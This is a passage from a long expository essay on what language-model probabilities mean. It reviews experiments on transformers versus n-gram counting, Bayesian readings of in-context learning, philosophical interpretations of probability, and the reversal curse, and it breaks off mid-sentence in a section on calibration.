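Nobody knows the true probabilities of English text, so nobody can compare a model's probabilities with them. In *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by inventing languages. In each language, the next symbol depended only on the last n − 1 symbols, so an n-gram model could represent the language exactly. They generated 50,000 strings from each language, trained transformers and counting models on them, and compared each model with the true distribution over strings using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match.

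Some of the languages were arbitrary, meaning that the probabilities after one context gave no information about those after any other. In the rest, a single set of parameters determined the probabilities after every context, so similar contexts had similar continuations. If a transformer works by counting what follows each context, it should do about as well as a counting model on both kinds of language. If it works by sharing what it learns between contexts, it should do badly on the arbitrary languages.

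The counting column shows the best result from several methods, including smoothing. The neural n-gram model learns a list of numbers for each symbol but reads only the last n − 1 symbols.

| Language | Counting | Transformer | Neural n-gram model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary, n = 6, 8 symbols | 3.0 | 67.1 | 60.9 |
| Arbitrary, n = 6, 16 symbols | 50.4 | 86.4 | 90.0 |
| Shared, n = 6, 16 symbols | 3.1 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
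| Shared, n = 4, 256 symbols | 5.0 | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| Shared, n = 8, 256 symbols | 67.6 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Shared, n = 12, 256 symbols | 89.9 | 34.0 | 11.2 |

The counting models easily beat the transformers on the arbitrary languages. With 8 symbols there are only 32,768 (8^5) contexts of five symbols, and the training strings evidently covered them well. With 16 symbols there are about a million, and the counting models did much worse, though still better than the transformers. Svete and Cotterell had already proved that a transformer can represent any n-gram model, so the transformers' poor results reflect what they learned from the data, not a limit on what a transformer can represent.

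On the languages with shared parameters, the transformers did far better than counting when n was 8 or 12, but counting still did slightly better with shorter contexts. The much simpler neural n-gram models did better than the transformers on all of these languages, so transformers are not the only models that can make use of sharing.

The experiment favours the networks in one respect, because Svete and colleagues built the shared languages by giving each context a list of numbers and applying softmax, as a network does. A good result on these languages does not establish that English has a similar structure. That requires evidence about English, such as the fact that networks trained on it predict new text much better than n-gram models do.

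### Numbers written as words

Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, used a language with a more familiar structure, the numbers from zero to two million written out in English, such as "forty six thousand seven hundred and seven". They chose a probability for every number, drew a sample one-tenth the size of the language, and trained a small transformer on the sample. The transformer had 6.3 million parameters and a design like that of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019).

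When all numbers were equally likely, roughly nine in ten never appeared in the training text. A table of how often each complete number appeared would have given these a probability of zero, making its divergence from the true distribution infinite. The trained model's divergence was 0.004. It did nearly as well, at 0.007, when the probabilities rose and fell in a wave that repeated every ten numbers. The last word of a number gives its position in such a wave, and the model could learn this from "one hundred and twelve" and apply it to "one hundred and thirty two". The conditional-probability account implies these results, but the frequency account cannot explain them without adding a rule for unseen cases.

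The model failed when the wave repeated every three numbers. Under the formula that Ranga and colleagues used, a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 should be about fourteen times as likely as one that leaves a remainder of 2, but the model gave them about the same probability. Its divergence was 0.73 after training, slightly worse than the 0.69 at the start. The remainder depends on all of a number's digits, so no single word determines whether the number is divisible by 3. The failure may not occur in larger models or with longer training, but this network learned a function that gives the wrong estimate for both seen and unseen numbers.

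The model also overestimated the probability of short numbers that occur inside longer ones. When all numbers were equally likely, it gave too high a probability to the numbers up to ten and the multiples of ten, with "one" the highest of these, and also to "one hundred". A plausible explanation is that "one" often ends a longer number, such as "two thousand and one", so the model learned to stop after "one" and did so too often when "one" was the first word. About 1.1 million of the two million numbers begin with "one", and only one of them stops there, so even a small excess in the probability of stopping is a large relative error.

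The same sharing between contexts that let the model handle unseen numbers would also explain the mistake. Ranga and colleagues suspect that models of natural language have a similar bias. They cite other researchers' finding that models are biased towards heads in coin tosses, possibly because "heads" is more common than "tails" in the training text.

### Which distributions a transformer can express

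Whether an ideally trained network could return the right probability after every context is a mathematical question, and the answer depends on the source distribution.

PARITY, the set of strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s, is a standard hard case. Michael Hahn's *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) considers a process that can stop only when the number of 1s so far is even. To give the right probability of stopping, a model has to determine whether that number is even, and changing any 0 to a 1 reverses the answer. Transformers use earlier tokens through a step called attention, which normally takes a weighted average over them, and in a long string a single symbol makes little difference to that average. Hahn proved that any given transformer of this kind will fail to model the process robustly as the strings get longer.

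Yang, Svete and colleagues (2025) give a more general answer for simplified transformers in *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers*, presented at ICLR in 2026. Most earlier results were about whether a transformer could accept or reject a complete string, while theirs are about generating a string one symbol at a time with probabilities, as language models do. In their main case, attention picks out exactly one earlier position instead of averaging. They prove that such transformers can express exactly the same distributions as a certain class of finite-state machines. These machines cannot track whether something has happened an even or an odd number of times, so the transformers cannot compute PARITY.

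Generating strings can be easier than recognising them. Some simplified transformers can generate "ab" repeated any number of times but cannot recognise the complete strings. Generating them requires only the last symbol, because "a" is always followed by "b", and "b" by either "a" or the end. The same transformers cannot generate repetitions of "aab", because what follows "a" depends on whether another "a" came just before it.

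These results are far from practice, since a real language model can presumably repeat "aab" without difficulty. The simplified transformers have no information about the positions of tokens, and Yang and colleagues leave more realistic designs to future work. The theorems also concern strings of unlimited length, so they do not explain why the small model failed on divisibility by 3. No number in that language has more than 20 tokens, and even the simplified transformers can express any pattern over a finite set of strings, so the model's failure was a failure to learn the pattern.

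These theorems are compatible with both accounts. They show that a particular kind of transformer cannot compute some source distributions exactly, so its estimates of those distributions must be wrong somewhere, however long it is trained. But a trained transformer might still be an n-gram model, because transformers can express n-gram models. We can find out whether it is one only by experimenting on trained models.

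### When the right answer is improbable text

People use language models for many tasks in which probability should not matter, such as reversing a list or decoding a cipher. McCoy, Yao and colleagues predicted that it would matter anyway, first in a 2023 preprint, *Embers of Autoregression*, and then in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024). Their method, which they call the teleological approach, is to work out what problem a system developed to solve and use this to guess where it will go wrong on other problems. They compare such failures to human back pain, which some biologists attribute to a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs.

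The argument uses Bayes' rule. The most probable output given an input is the one with the highest value of

P(input | output) × P(output)

In a cipher, only one message could have produced the coded text, so P(input | output) is zero for every other message and P(output) should make no difference. But a network estimates P(input | output) imperfectly and will give wrong messages more than zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives 0.9 to the correct message and 0.1 to a wrong one, but the wrong message is 20 times as probable as a piece of English. Multiplying P(input | output) by P(output) then gives the wrong message the higher score, by a ratio of 2 to 0.9.

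McCoy and colleagues found errors of this kind. In one test, GPT-4 should have decoded a sentence as "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons", but it wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". Across five tasks and five models, accuracy was usually higher when the correct output was more probable. GPT-4 decoded a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places with 51% accuracy when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. For reversing a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. When models counted the words in a list, accuracy often jumped at multiples of ten, the numbers people write most often.

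This does not show that the models were consulting a table of frequencies. The test sentences included "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" as a probable one and "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" as a less probable one. Very likely neither had ever occurred, and a table of complete sentences would then give zero to both. McCoy and colleagues estimated the probabilities with GPT-2, not by counting. The effect requires graded estimates for new text, so it is the kind of thing a learned conditional distribution would produce, in a setting where the user would rather it didn't. (A smoothed n-gram model could also rank the sentences, so the effect tells against exact counting only.)

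How often a task occurs had a separate and more direct effect. Shifting letters by 13 places is a convention on internet forums and over 100 times as common online as shifting them by 12, though the two are equally hard. GPT-4 was at least 50% accurate on the most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and below 3% on every other shift. On one of the rare shifts, it answered with a famous line from *Hamlet*. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, so it seems to have learned something more general, but it was also better at 13.

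McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder for the models than others, not that they are impossible. They used simple prompts, and more elaborate ones can raise accuracy a lot. All five models had also been through post-training, so the results concern the accuracy of assistants, not the probabilities that pretrained models assign. The researchers attribute the effects to next-token prediction because it makes up most of the training, but they say any system that models the distribution of text would probably show a similar sensitivity.

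In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, published later in 2024, McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to work through problems before answering. The model's accuracy on the 13-place cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also produced more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable. Task frequency had a much weaker effect. On the original tests, o1-preview did about equally well on common and rare versions of a task, and the difference reappeared only when the researchers made the tests harder. For example, sorting words into reverse alphabetical order became harder than normal sorting when every word began with "i".

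Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the accuracy figures are not a reliable guide to current systems. Task frequency also affected o1-preview less than it affected GPT-4, which suggests that at least some of the sensitivity depends on how a model is trained and used.

### What remains of each account

The frequency account fails as a claim that a network's probabilities equal the relative frequencies in its training text. A network can give nearly correct probabilities to numbers it never saw, and it does much worse than a real table on a language where a table is the right tool. The account also fails with smoothing or a longest-match rule added, since Nguyen's best rule fixed in advance matched a small model's top token only 57% of the time.

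The weaker claim that frequencies have a large and lasting influence on what a network computes still holds. They approximate its output fairly well early in training and after very common contexts. They also affect which tasks it learns well and the direction of its errors. It is therefore correct to say loosely that language models "reflect the statistics of their training text", but this does not specify what probabilities a model will produce in a particular context.

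The conditional-probability account does better, if "estimates" does not have to mean "estimates accurately". The model trained on number words returned a probability for every number but was badly wrong about the ones in the three-number wave. A defender of the account can blame any error on poor estimation, so the account is testable only when we have known probabilities to compare the estimates with. Svete and Ranga and their colleagues had these because they wrote them down before training. Nobody has written down the probabilities for English, and it is not obvious what they would be probabilities of.

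## What the probabilities are probabilities of

The conditional-probability account treats a language model as an estimator of the source distribution, from which the training text was supposedly sampled. This leaves open what kind of thing the source distribution is and whether it exists.

Presumably nobody had written the prompt "My aunt's octopus is bad at chess because it keeps eating the" before this report. A pretrained model might give "pieces" a probability of 0.4 and "pawns" 0.2 (invented figures). If 0.4 is an estimate, there should be a correct value for it to approximate. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what a probability is, and most of them have trouble with this prompt.

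### Frequencies in real text

According to finite frequentism, the probability of an outcome is its relative frequency among the cases that actually occur. The octopus prompt has no earlier cases, so the relative frequency of "pieces" after it is 0 ÷ 0. If somebody now finished the sentence with "bishops", the probability of "bishops" would become 1.

Alan Hájek (1996) gives fifteen arguments against finite frequentism in *“Mises redux” — Redux*, some of which concern small numbers of cases. If a coin is only ever tossed once, finite frequentism implies that its probability of heads is either 0 or 1. If it is tossed an odd number of times, finite frequentism implies that it cannot be fair. More basically, we use frequencies as evidence about probabilities. A fair coin can happen to land heads seven times in ten, which would be impossible if its probability of heads were just that frequency.

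Using more text does not help much. *Beyond the Black Box* (Dalal and Misra, 2024) describes an ideal table that a language model approximates, with a row for every possible prompt of 8,000 tokens and a column for each of 50,000 possible next tokens. The table covers all the text that is "found (or can be generated) in the world". The octopus row is empty if the table includes only text found in the world. Including text that people could write would fill the row, but somebody would have to specify how often people would write each continuation, because there are no occurrences to count.

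### An endless corpus

Hypothetical frequentism replaces the missing cases with imagined ones. It defines the probability of an outcome as the limit its relative frequency would approach if the cases went on forever. Hájek criticizes this view too, in *Fifteen Arguments Against Hypothetical Frequentism*. He argues that there may be no fact about how an infinite series that never happens would have turned out. He also argues that a fair coin could land heads on every toss forever, and the limit would then be 1 instead of 1/2. That sequence has a probability of zero, but so does every other infinite sequence of tosses, and one of them would have to occur.

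The limit also depends on the order of the cases. If heads and tails alternate, the relative frequency of heads approaches 1/2. If the same infinite set of tosses is rearranged so that two heads come before each tail, it approaches 2/3. Tosses of a single coin have an order in time, but an endless corpus would come from billions of people writing simultaneously, so it would have no obvious order. English would also turn into another language long before the frequencies converged.

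*Hypothetical frequencies as approximations* defends a more modest use of the idea, treating the infinite series as an inexact description of something real. That seems fair for common contexts. An engineer who says that "to" follows "want" two times in three in the long run is predicting roughly what a much larger collection of similar text would contain. But no collection of similar text is likely to contain many copies of the octopus prompt, so the infinite series for that prompt has no long finite series to approximate.

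### Which texts count

Even when there are plenty of cases, somebody has to decide which ones to include, which is known as the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025) illustrate it in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* with a rodeo where only 10 of the 1,000 people present paid for admission. Alfred was there, so there seems to be a 99% chance that he did not pay. But Alfred is a former boy scout, and 9 of the 10 former scouts there paid, so among former scouts the chance is 10%. He is also Canadian, and two of the three Canadians there paid, so among Canadians it is 33%. The narrowest class, Canadian former scouts, contains only Alfred.

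The exact context is the narrowest class for a next token, and it too is usually empty or nearly so. We can choose a wider class by backing off to the last few words or by treating "cat" and "dog" as one word, but these give different classes. Roth and Tolbert say that training a model amounts to finding such groupings automatically and does not avoid the problem.

They argue that the problem shrinks when a model makes many predictions. Suppose that in each of ten thousand contexts, one model gives a particular next token a probability of about 0.7 and another gives the same token about 0.3. If those tokens actually came next 65% of the time, the second model is badly wrong about this group of contexts, and raising its probabilities there would improve it. Two models therefore cannot both fit the evidence if they disagree widely over a large share of cases, though they can still disagree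 about individual cases such as Alfred or the octopus.

This argument assumes that both models are predicting cases from the same distribution. For language models, developers partly determine that distribution by deciding how much of the training text should be web pages, books or computer code, and these choices change the probability of "pieces" after "eating the". Comparing two models on a shared test text would show which one predicts that text better, but the English language does not determine the right proportion of chess forums to children's stories.

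Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects other informative theories of probability besides frequentism. His partial solution is that every probability is conditional on something. On this view, "pieces" has one probability given the prompt and a certain population of texts, and another given the prompt and a different population. Asking for its probability without any condition is a mistake. He concedes that we still have to decide which of these probabilities to rely on.

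### Conditional probability without the ratio

Textbooks usually define conditional probability as a ratio:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) ÷ P(B)

The ratio is undefined when P(B) is zero. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argues that it is therefore not an adequate analysis of conditional probability, since we often know the conditional probability in such cases. In one of his examples, which comes from the mathematician Émile Borel, a point is chosen at random on the surface of a perfectly round Earth. Given that the point lies on the equator, the probability that it lies in the western hemisphere is surely 1/2. But the equator has no area, so the probability of landing on it is zero and the ratio is undefined.

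A defender of the ratio could replace the equator with a thin strip around it and let the strip shrink, but Hájek replies that the answer then depends on the strip's shape. If the strip stays wider in the west than in the east as it shrinks, the limit can be more than 1/2. Andrey Kolmogorov, whose 1933 axioms made the ratio standard, had a more sophisticated definition that gives 1/2. Hájek thinks this definition also fails, because a conditional probability can be definite even when P(B) is vague or has no value. He proposes taking conditional probability as the basic notion and requiring it to equal the ratio whenever both parts of the ratio have definite values and P(B) is above zero.

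The equator example depends on there being uncountably many points. Texts of finite length over a fixed vocabulary can be put in a list, so a distribution can give every one of them a positive probability, and a language model with softmax does. Zero denominators are therefore a problem only for the table of counts, and the ratio works inside the model. If we divide the probability that a text begins with the octopus prompt plus "pieces" by the probability that it begins with the octopus prompt, we get back 0.4.

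Hájek's argument about missing values is more relevant. It is hard to say how likely anyone is to write a sentence about an aunt's octopus, but a person who asks the model to continue that sentence doesn't need to know. The network also works in the order Hájek recommends. It computes the conditional probabilities directly, and the probabilities of whole strings follow from these by the chain rule.

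### The tendencies of writers

Perhaps the 0.4 describes a tendency of the people who write the text. On a propensity theory, a probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, such as the tendency of a coin and the hand tossing it to produce heads. That tendency can exist even if nobody ever tosses the coin, so a writer could have a tendency to continue the octopus prompt with "pieces" without ever having seen the prompt.

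Individual writers differ, though. Suppose half of them have a propensity of 0.7 to write "pieces" and the other half a propensity of 0.1. The best prediction for a writer we know nothing about is 0.4, but no writer has that propensity. The prompt is also evidence about its author, because people who would write about a chess-playing octopus are not a random sample of people. Showing the prompt to a hundred people and asking each for the next word would involve real propensities, as in the human completions that Jacobs and Grobol used. But a model trained on the web estimates how authors continue their own sentences rather than how volunteers complete sentences written by others.

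Another difficulty, which the philosopher Paul Humphreys pointed out in the 1980s, is that propensities run from causes to effects. There is a probability that an author is British given that she wrote "colour", but her spelling has no tendency to make her British. Many useful conditional probabilities run from effects to causes, including probabilities about who wrote the text in a prompt, so conditional probabilities cannot all be propensities.

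In 1969, Noam Chomsky dismissed the notion of the "probability of a sentence" as "an entirely useless one, under any known interpretation of this term". He had in mind something like a writer's propensity to produce the sentence. He argued that nobody could empirically distinguish the probability of his producing a given English sentence from that of his producing a given Japanese one, since both are practically zero. He also thought that making the probability relative to a situation would not help, because we can make a sentence as probable as we like by inventing a suitable situation.

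Two sentences can both be too rare for us to measure their probabilities by counting, even if one is much more probable than the other. The chain rule expresses a sentence's probability as a product of conditional probabilities, many of which are large enough to check. Suppose one forecaster gives English and Japanese equal chances at the start of each of Chomsky's next thousand sentences, while another is almost certain of English. If all the sentences are in English, the first forecaster's log loss is higher by about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) per sentence, or about 693 in total. This approach also avoids the problem of invented situations, because the context is the preceding text, which anyone can inspect.

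The word "useless" was wrong, because speech recognisers chose between transcriptions by comparing the probabilities of word sequences, and Pereira's small model could rank Chomsky's two strings correctly. The phrase "under any known interpretation" is harder to answer. An engineer can use a number successfully without knowing what it is the probability of, and the frequency and propensity interpretations have difficulties with new sentences.

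### A rational reader's expectations

Many philosophers and statisticians take probabilities to be degrees of belief. Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of this view, explained them through betting. If you think £0.40 is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the next word is "pieces", your probability for "pieces" is 0.4. Because degrees of belief do not require repeated cases, this theory applies to the octopus prompt as easily as to any other.

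This reading doesn't require the network to have beliefs, although some researchers do look for belief-like states inside models. The 0.4 could describe what a rational reader would expect after learning about language only from the training text. But rational readers who start from different assumptions can reach different conclusions from the same evidence, so there may be no single right value for the 0.4 to approximate.

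Rationality does restrict degrees of belief, however. If somebody will pay £0.40 for the ticket on "pieces" and £0.70 for a ticket on any other word, we can sell them both for £1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay out £1, so the buyer loses £0.10 whatever the next word is. A person is coherent if no set of bets that they regard as fair guarantees a loss, which requires their degrees of belief to obey the rules of probability. Bayesians add a rule about learning: after new evidence, a person's degree of belief in something should equal their earlier degree of belief conditional on that evidence. We can therefore partly test the degree-of-belief reading by checking whether a model's probabilities meet these requirements.

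### Scores without a true distribution

A more sceptical option is to stop looking for a right answer. The statistician Philip Dawid proposed in 1984 that we judge a forecaster only by comparing its forecasts with what then happened. If the octopus sentence continues with "pieces", a model that gave that word a probability of 0.4 has a loss of 0.92, and one that gave it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. We can add up these losses over a long text and prefer the model with the lower total, without assuming that the text came from any distribution.

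Some guarantees hold on this basis too. Suppose we have k forecasters and take the average of their probabilities for a whole text. The average cannot be less than 1/k times the probability that the best forecaster gave, even if all the others gave the text a probability of zero. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

total loss of the average ≤ total loss of the best forecaster + ln k

With a thousand forecasters, the average loses at most 6.9 more than the best of them over the entire text, however long it is and wherever it came from. To make these predictions one token at a time, we start by giving the forecasters equal weights that sum to 1. After each token, we multiply each forecaster's weight by the probability it gave to that token, then rescale the weights so they sum to 1 again. This procedure is Bayes' rule, so even someone who doesn't believe in a true distribution can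 justify Bayesian updating as a way to keep the loss low.

Scores are enough for choosing between models and training them. They are less informative about a single new prompt, because the model's prediction cannot be scored until somebody writes the next word, and then only once. To infer from a low loss on past text that a model will do well on future text, we must also assume that the two are similar, which again raises the question of which texts count.

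### Three tosses of a coin

A coin gives a simple example of Bayesian prediction. Suppose we don't know the coin's probability of heads, θ, and start with a uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The coin then lands heads, heads, tails. If we estimate the probability of heads on the next toss as the fraction of past tosses that landed heads, we get 2/3.

The Bayesian calculation instead averages over all the values of θ, with more weight on those that make the observed tosses probable. A coin with a given θ produces heads, heads, tails with probability θ²(1 − θ), and another head after them with probability θ³(1 − θ). Dividing the average of the second expression by the average of the first gives

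P(heads | heads, heads, tails) = (1/20) ÷ (1/12) = 3/5

This is the posterior predictive probability, the prediction we get by averaging over the coin's unknown bias. After h heads in n tosses, a uniform prior gives a probability of (h + 1) ÷ (n + 2) that the next toss is heads. Other priors give different probabilities. As the number of tosses grows, the difference from the observed frequency, h ÷ n, shrinks toward zero.

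Like the 2/3, the 3/5 is a relative frequency, but it comes from counting across the training text instead of within the context. Suppose the training text contains billions of short sequences, each from a new coin with its own randomly chosen θ. About 60% of the sequences that begin with heads, heads, tails will continue with heads. A network that minimises its loss on this text will therefore learn to give the Bayesian answer. A table of counts will also give it, as long as the sequences are short enough for every context to recur often.

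Researchers already train networks this way on purpose. They generate artificial datasets from a chosen prior and train a transformer to predict one held-out value in each. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (2026) studies such models, called prior-data fitted networks. Given a real dataset, such as house prices at various locations, a trained network returns an approximate posterior predictive distribution in a single pass, without changing its parameters.

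### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

When a prompt contains a few examples of a task, a pretrained language model can often continue the pattern, although its parameters stay the same. This is called in-context learning. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that the model is in effect inferring what kind of document the prompt comes from. They treated the training text as a mixture of documents, each with a hidden concept governing its content, and proved that, under certain conditions, an ideal predictor of such text will infer the concept behind the examples in a prompt.

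Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all lists pairing countries with cities give the capital and half give the largest city, and that writers get each entry right nine times in ten and otherwise write the other city. After "Australia:", "Canberra" and "Sydney" are equally probable. If "Turkey: Ankara" comes before it, the probability that the list gives capitals rises from 0.5 to 0.9, because a list of capitals would contain that entry with probability 0.9 and a list of largest cities with probability 0.1. The probability of "Canberra" is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, even if nobody has written the two entries together before.

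This is a version of the conditional-probability account, since the posterior predictive is the conditional probability when the source is a mixture. It also blurs the contrast between frequencies and degrees of belief, because the prior in this example, the share of lists that give capitals, is a fact about the training text rather than an opinion.

Dalal and Misra extend the Bayesian reading from in-context learning to all text generation, treating the pretrained model as the prior and the prompt as new evidence. In support, they show how a Llama model's next-token probabilities change as examples accumulate. But almost any sensible predictor would shift towards the pattern in the examples. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) makes this criticism of earlier work in general, arguing that nobody knows the true posterior in natural language, so nobody can tell whether a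 model computes it or uses a rule of thumb that gives similar answers.

When the data come from an artificial source, the true posterior can be computed. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal reported in 2024 that sufficiently capable transformers track the Bayesian prediction on several families of functions and on mixtures of them, but depart from it on functions outside the families in their training data. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) uses a stricter test than agreement in average loss. It computes the exact posterior predictive distribution after each number of observed tokens and tests whether that distribution also predicts how a transformer responds to controlled changes in the source. Such tests can show what transformers can learn from a known mixture, which is a weaker result than one about models trained on the web.

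*Density Estimation with LLMs* (Liu, Boullé and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama-2, a model trained on ordinary text, with one Bayesian method. The study gave Llama-2 up to 200 two-digit numbers, drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and recorded its probabilities for the next number. Llama-2 started with roughly equal probabilities for all 100 numbers and moved towards the true distribution. The Bayesian method started in the same place but moved more slowly, because it adds one imaginary observation of each number, and these 100 imaginary observations still make up a third of the total after 200 real ones. Llama-2's probabilities changed more like those of a kernel density estimator, which spreads each observation over the neighbouring numbers, so that seeing 41 also raises the probability of 42.

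The result is evidence against one prior, but not against Bayesian prediction in general. A Bayesian who expected neighbouring numbers to have similar probabilities would also raise the probability of 42 after seeing 41. This flexibility weakens the Bayesian reading, because a defender can often find a prior that fits the model's behaviour afterwards. A better test would not depend on the choice of prior.

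### The martingale test

A Bayesian cannot expect to change their mind in a particular direction. After heads, heads, tails, the prediction for the next toss is 3/5. If that toss is heads, the prediction for the one after it rises to 4/6, and if it is tails, the prediction falls to 3/6. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, is

3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 3/5

The expected value of the next prediction equals the current prediction. This is the martingale property, and it holds for every prior on θ, not only the uniform one.

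Some reasonable-looking methods fail the test that the current prediction should equal the weighted average of the possible next predictions. With two outcomes and the constant a set to 0.1, the smoothing formula from the speech recognisers gives heads a probability of 0.633 after heads, heads, tails. One more toss will move this to 0.7 or 0.5, and the weighted average of those is 0.627, so the prediction is expected to fall slightly even before the coin is tossed. Plain counting passes, since 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 2/4 = 2/3. Failing the test is therefore evidence against this kind of Bayesian prediction, but passing it is only weak evidence in favour.

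Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) applied the test to language models in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* Their example is a clinical trial of 100 patients with results for 50 so far. To decide whether to stop the trial early, a company might have a language model generate the missing results one at a time, each conditional on the earlier ones. The order of the patients doesn't matter, so the predicted recovery rate for patient 100 should on average be the same as for patient 51. If the predicted rate drifts, the model is producing evidence without any new data, which the researchers call an "introspective hallucination".

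In the simplest test, Falck and colleagues gave models the results of 50 coin tosses with a known probability of heads and had them generate many continuations. Over 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more common over 100 further tosses. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and in a test with written descriptions of patients' symptoms and diseases, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated. As the number of observed tosses grew, the uncertainty of Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly, while Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the right rate.

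They put less weight on the long continuations, because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 100 steps. They also suggest that post-training may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on the coin tosses, so some of the failures may not apply to pretrained models.

Every language model defines a distribution over whole sequences, and its next-token probabilities are conditional probabilities under that distribution. Falck and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they conclude that a model which fails their martingale test is "not following any reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning". The martingale property also requires the model to treat later tosses like earlier ones. The researchers call such data exchangeable, meaning that any reordering of the sequence has the same probability.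 Real coin tosses are exchangeable, but a list of tosses on a web page may not be, because its author may have made it up, and people who invent coin tosses tend to avoid long runs. A Bayesian who allowed for this would also fail the test.

The failures refute the claim that these models treat such data as a standard Bayesian statistician would. This is what matters to the company with the clinical trial, because it knows that the order of the data is irrelevant and needs predictions that don't depend on it. The failures also show that a model's probabilities can be reasonable as predictions of text about coins without being reasonable as predictions of coin flips.

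### Coherent about strings, incoherent about facts

The chain rule makes a language model's probabilities coherent in one respect. They sum to 1 over all complete texts, so a set of bets on which text will appear, priced at those probabilities, cannot lose money in every case. But most things people have beliefs about are not texts. The proposition that Canberra is the capital of Australia can be expressed in many ways, and the rules of probability for strings do not link the different wordings by their shared meaning.

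Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 after "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and 0.3 after "Is it false that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" As degrees of belief in a proposition and its negation, these should sum to 1, but they sum to 1.2. As next-token probabilities, they don't conflict, because they are conditional on different contexts. Both could even be correct estimates of what people write, since different people write the two questions and some of those who answer the second will misread it.

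Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths looked for such conflicts in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024). They asked models to judge the probabilities of related events and checked the answers against identities that any coherent set of judgments must satisfy, such as

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B)

The judgments often broke the identities in systematic ways that resemble human errors. The models wrote these judgments out as numbers, which are different from the probabilities of the tokens in their answers. Zhu and Griffiths suggest an explanation that psychologists have also applied to people, in which each judgment combines a small sample with a prior that pulls it towards one half. Suppose the coherent values are 0.6 for the whole and 0.3 for each of its two parts, and the prior pulls these to 0.58 and 0.34. The parts then add up to 0.68, more than the 0.58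 for the whole. On this account, the incoherence is a by-product of applying Bayesian inference to each judgment separately.

*The Reversal Curse*, a 2023 paper by Lukas Berglund and colleagues, describes a more striking failure. The researchers trained models further on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, and then asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The models gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. The researchers found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33%. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

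A rational reader who learns that Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* can say both who composed it and what Hawthorne composed. Training changed the probability the models gave to one string following another without making the corresponding change for the reverse order, so it was not equivalent to learning the proposition. Unlike the two answers about Canberra, this cannot be explained as an accurate estimate of what people write, because hardly anyone who begins a sentence with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is" would continue with a random name. The reversal curse is therefore a failure by the conditional-probability account's own standard. It also shows that sharing between contexts does not extend to every pair of contexts with the same subject.

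This failure comes from what models learn from training text, since they could reverse the statement about the composer when it was in the prompt. Golovneva and colleagues at Meta reported in 2024 that training on text in both its normal order and a reversed order, with names kept intact, greatly reduced the problem. The percentages above also come from models that developers have since replaced. However, the chain rule still doesn't guarantee consistency across different wordings of a fact, so a newer model will be consistent only to the extent that its training has made it so.

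## What the numbers mean once a model is trained to answer

In the conditional-probability account, a pretrained model estimates how text continues. But most people use an assistant, and they want a good answer and sometimes also want to know how likely it is to be true. Wagner and Abend argue that the distribution of text, the distribution of best answers and the probabilities of events are different things, and that many researchers have measured one and drawn conclusions about another.

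### One coin, three answers

Their example is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. How much probability should a model give to "heads"?

If the prompt is the beginning of a story about somebody tossing the coin, the probability of "heads" depends on writers' habits. Writers might choose heads 70% of the time (an invented figure) because the word comes to mind first, and a perfect model of their text would give it 0.7. The frequencies in the text would match the coin's only if people wrote about real tosses and reported all of them faithfully. Even honest writers leave out what seems obvious. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

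If the prompt asks for a guess, the best answer is "heads" every time. That is right 60% of the time, while guessing heads for 60% of tosses and tails for the rest is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. A model trained to be accurate should therefore give "heads" a probability of 1. A pretrained model should too, if the text it learned from contains sensible guesses in that situation, so the difference depends on the prompt as well as the training. Shannon's volunteer was also trying to name the right letter in the Jefferson biography, rather than to choose letters in proportion to their probabilities.

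A user who wants the 60% can ask for it. Wagner and Abend call this second-order prediction, because the model states a probability in its answer. "60%" is then the most accurate answer available, so a model has no reason to exaggerate. Developers can also reward such answers without knowing the coin's bias. Suppose the model states a probability q for heads and the penalty is (1 − q)² if the coin lands heads and q² if it lands tails. The average penalty is

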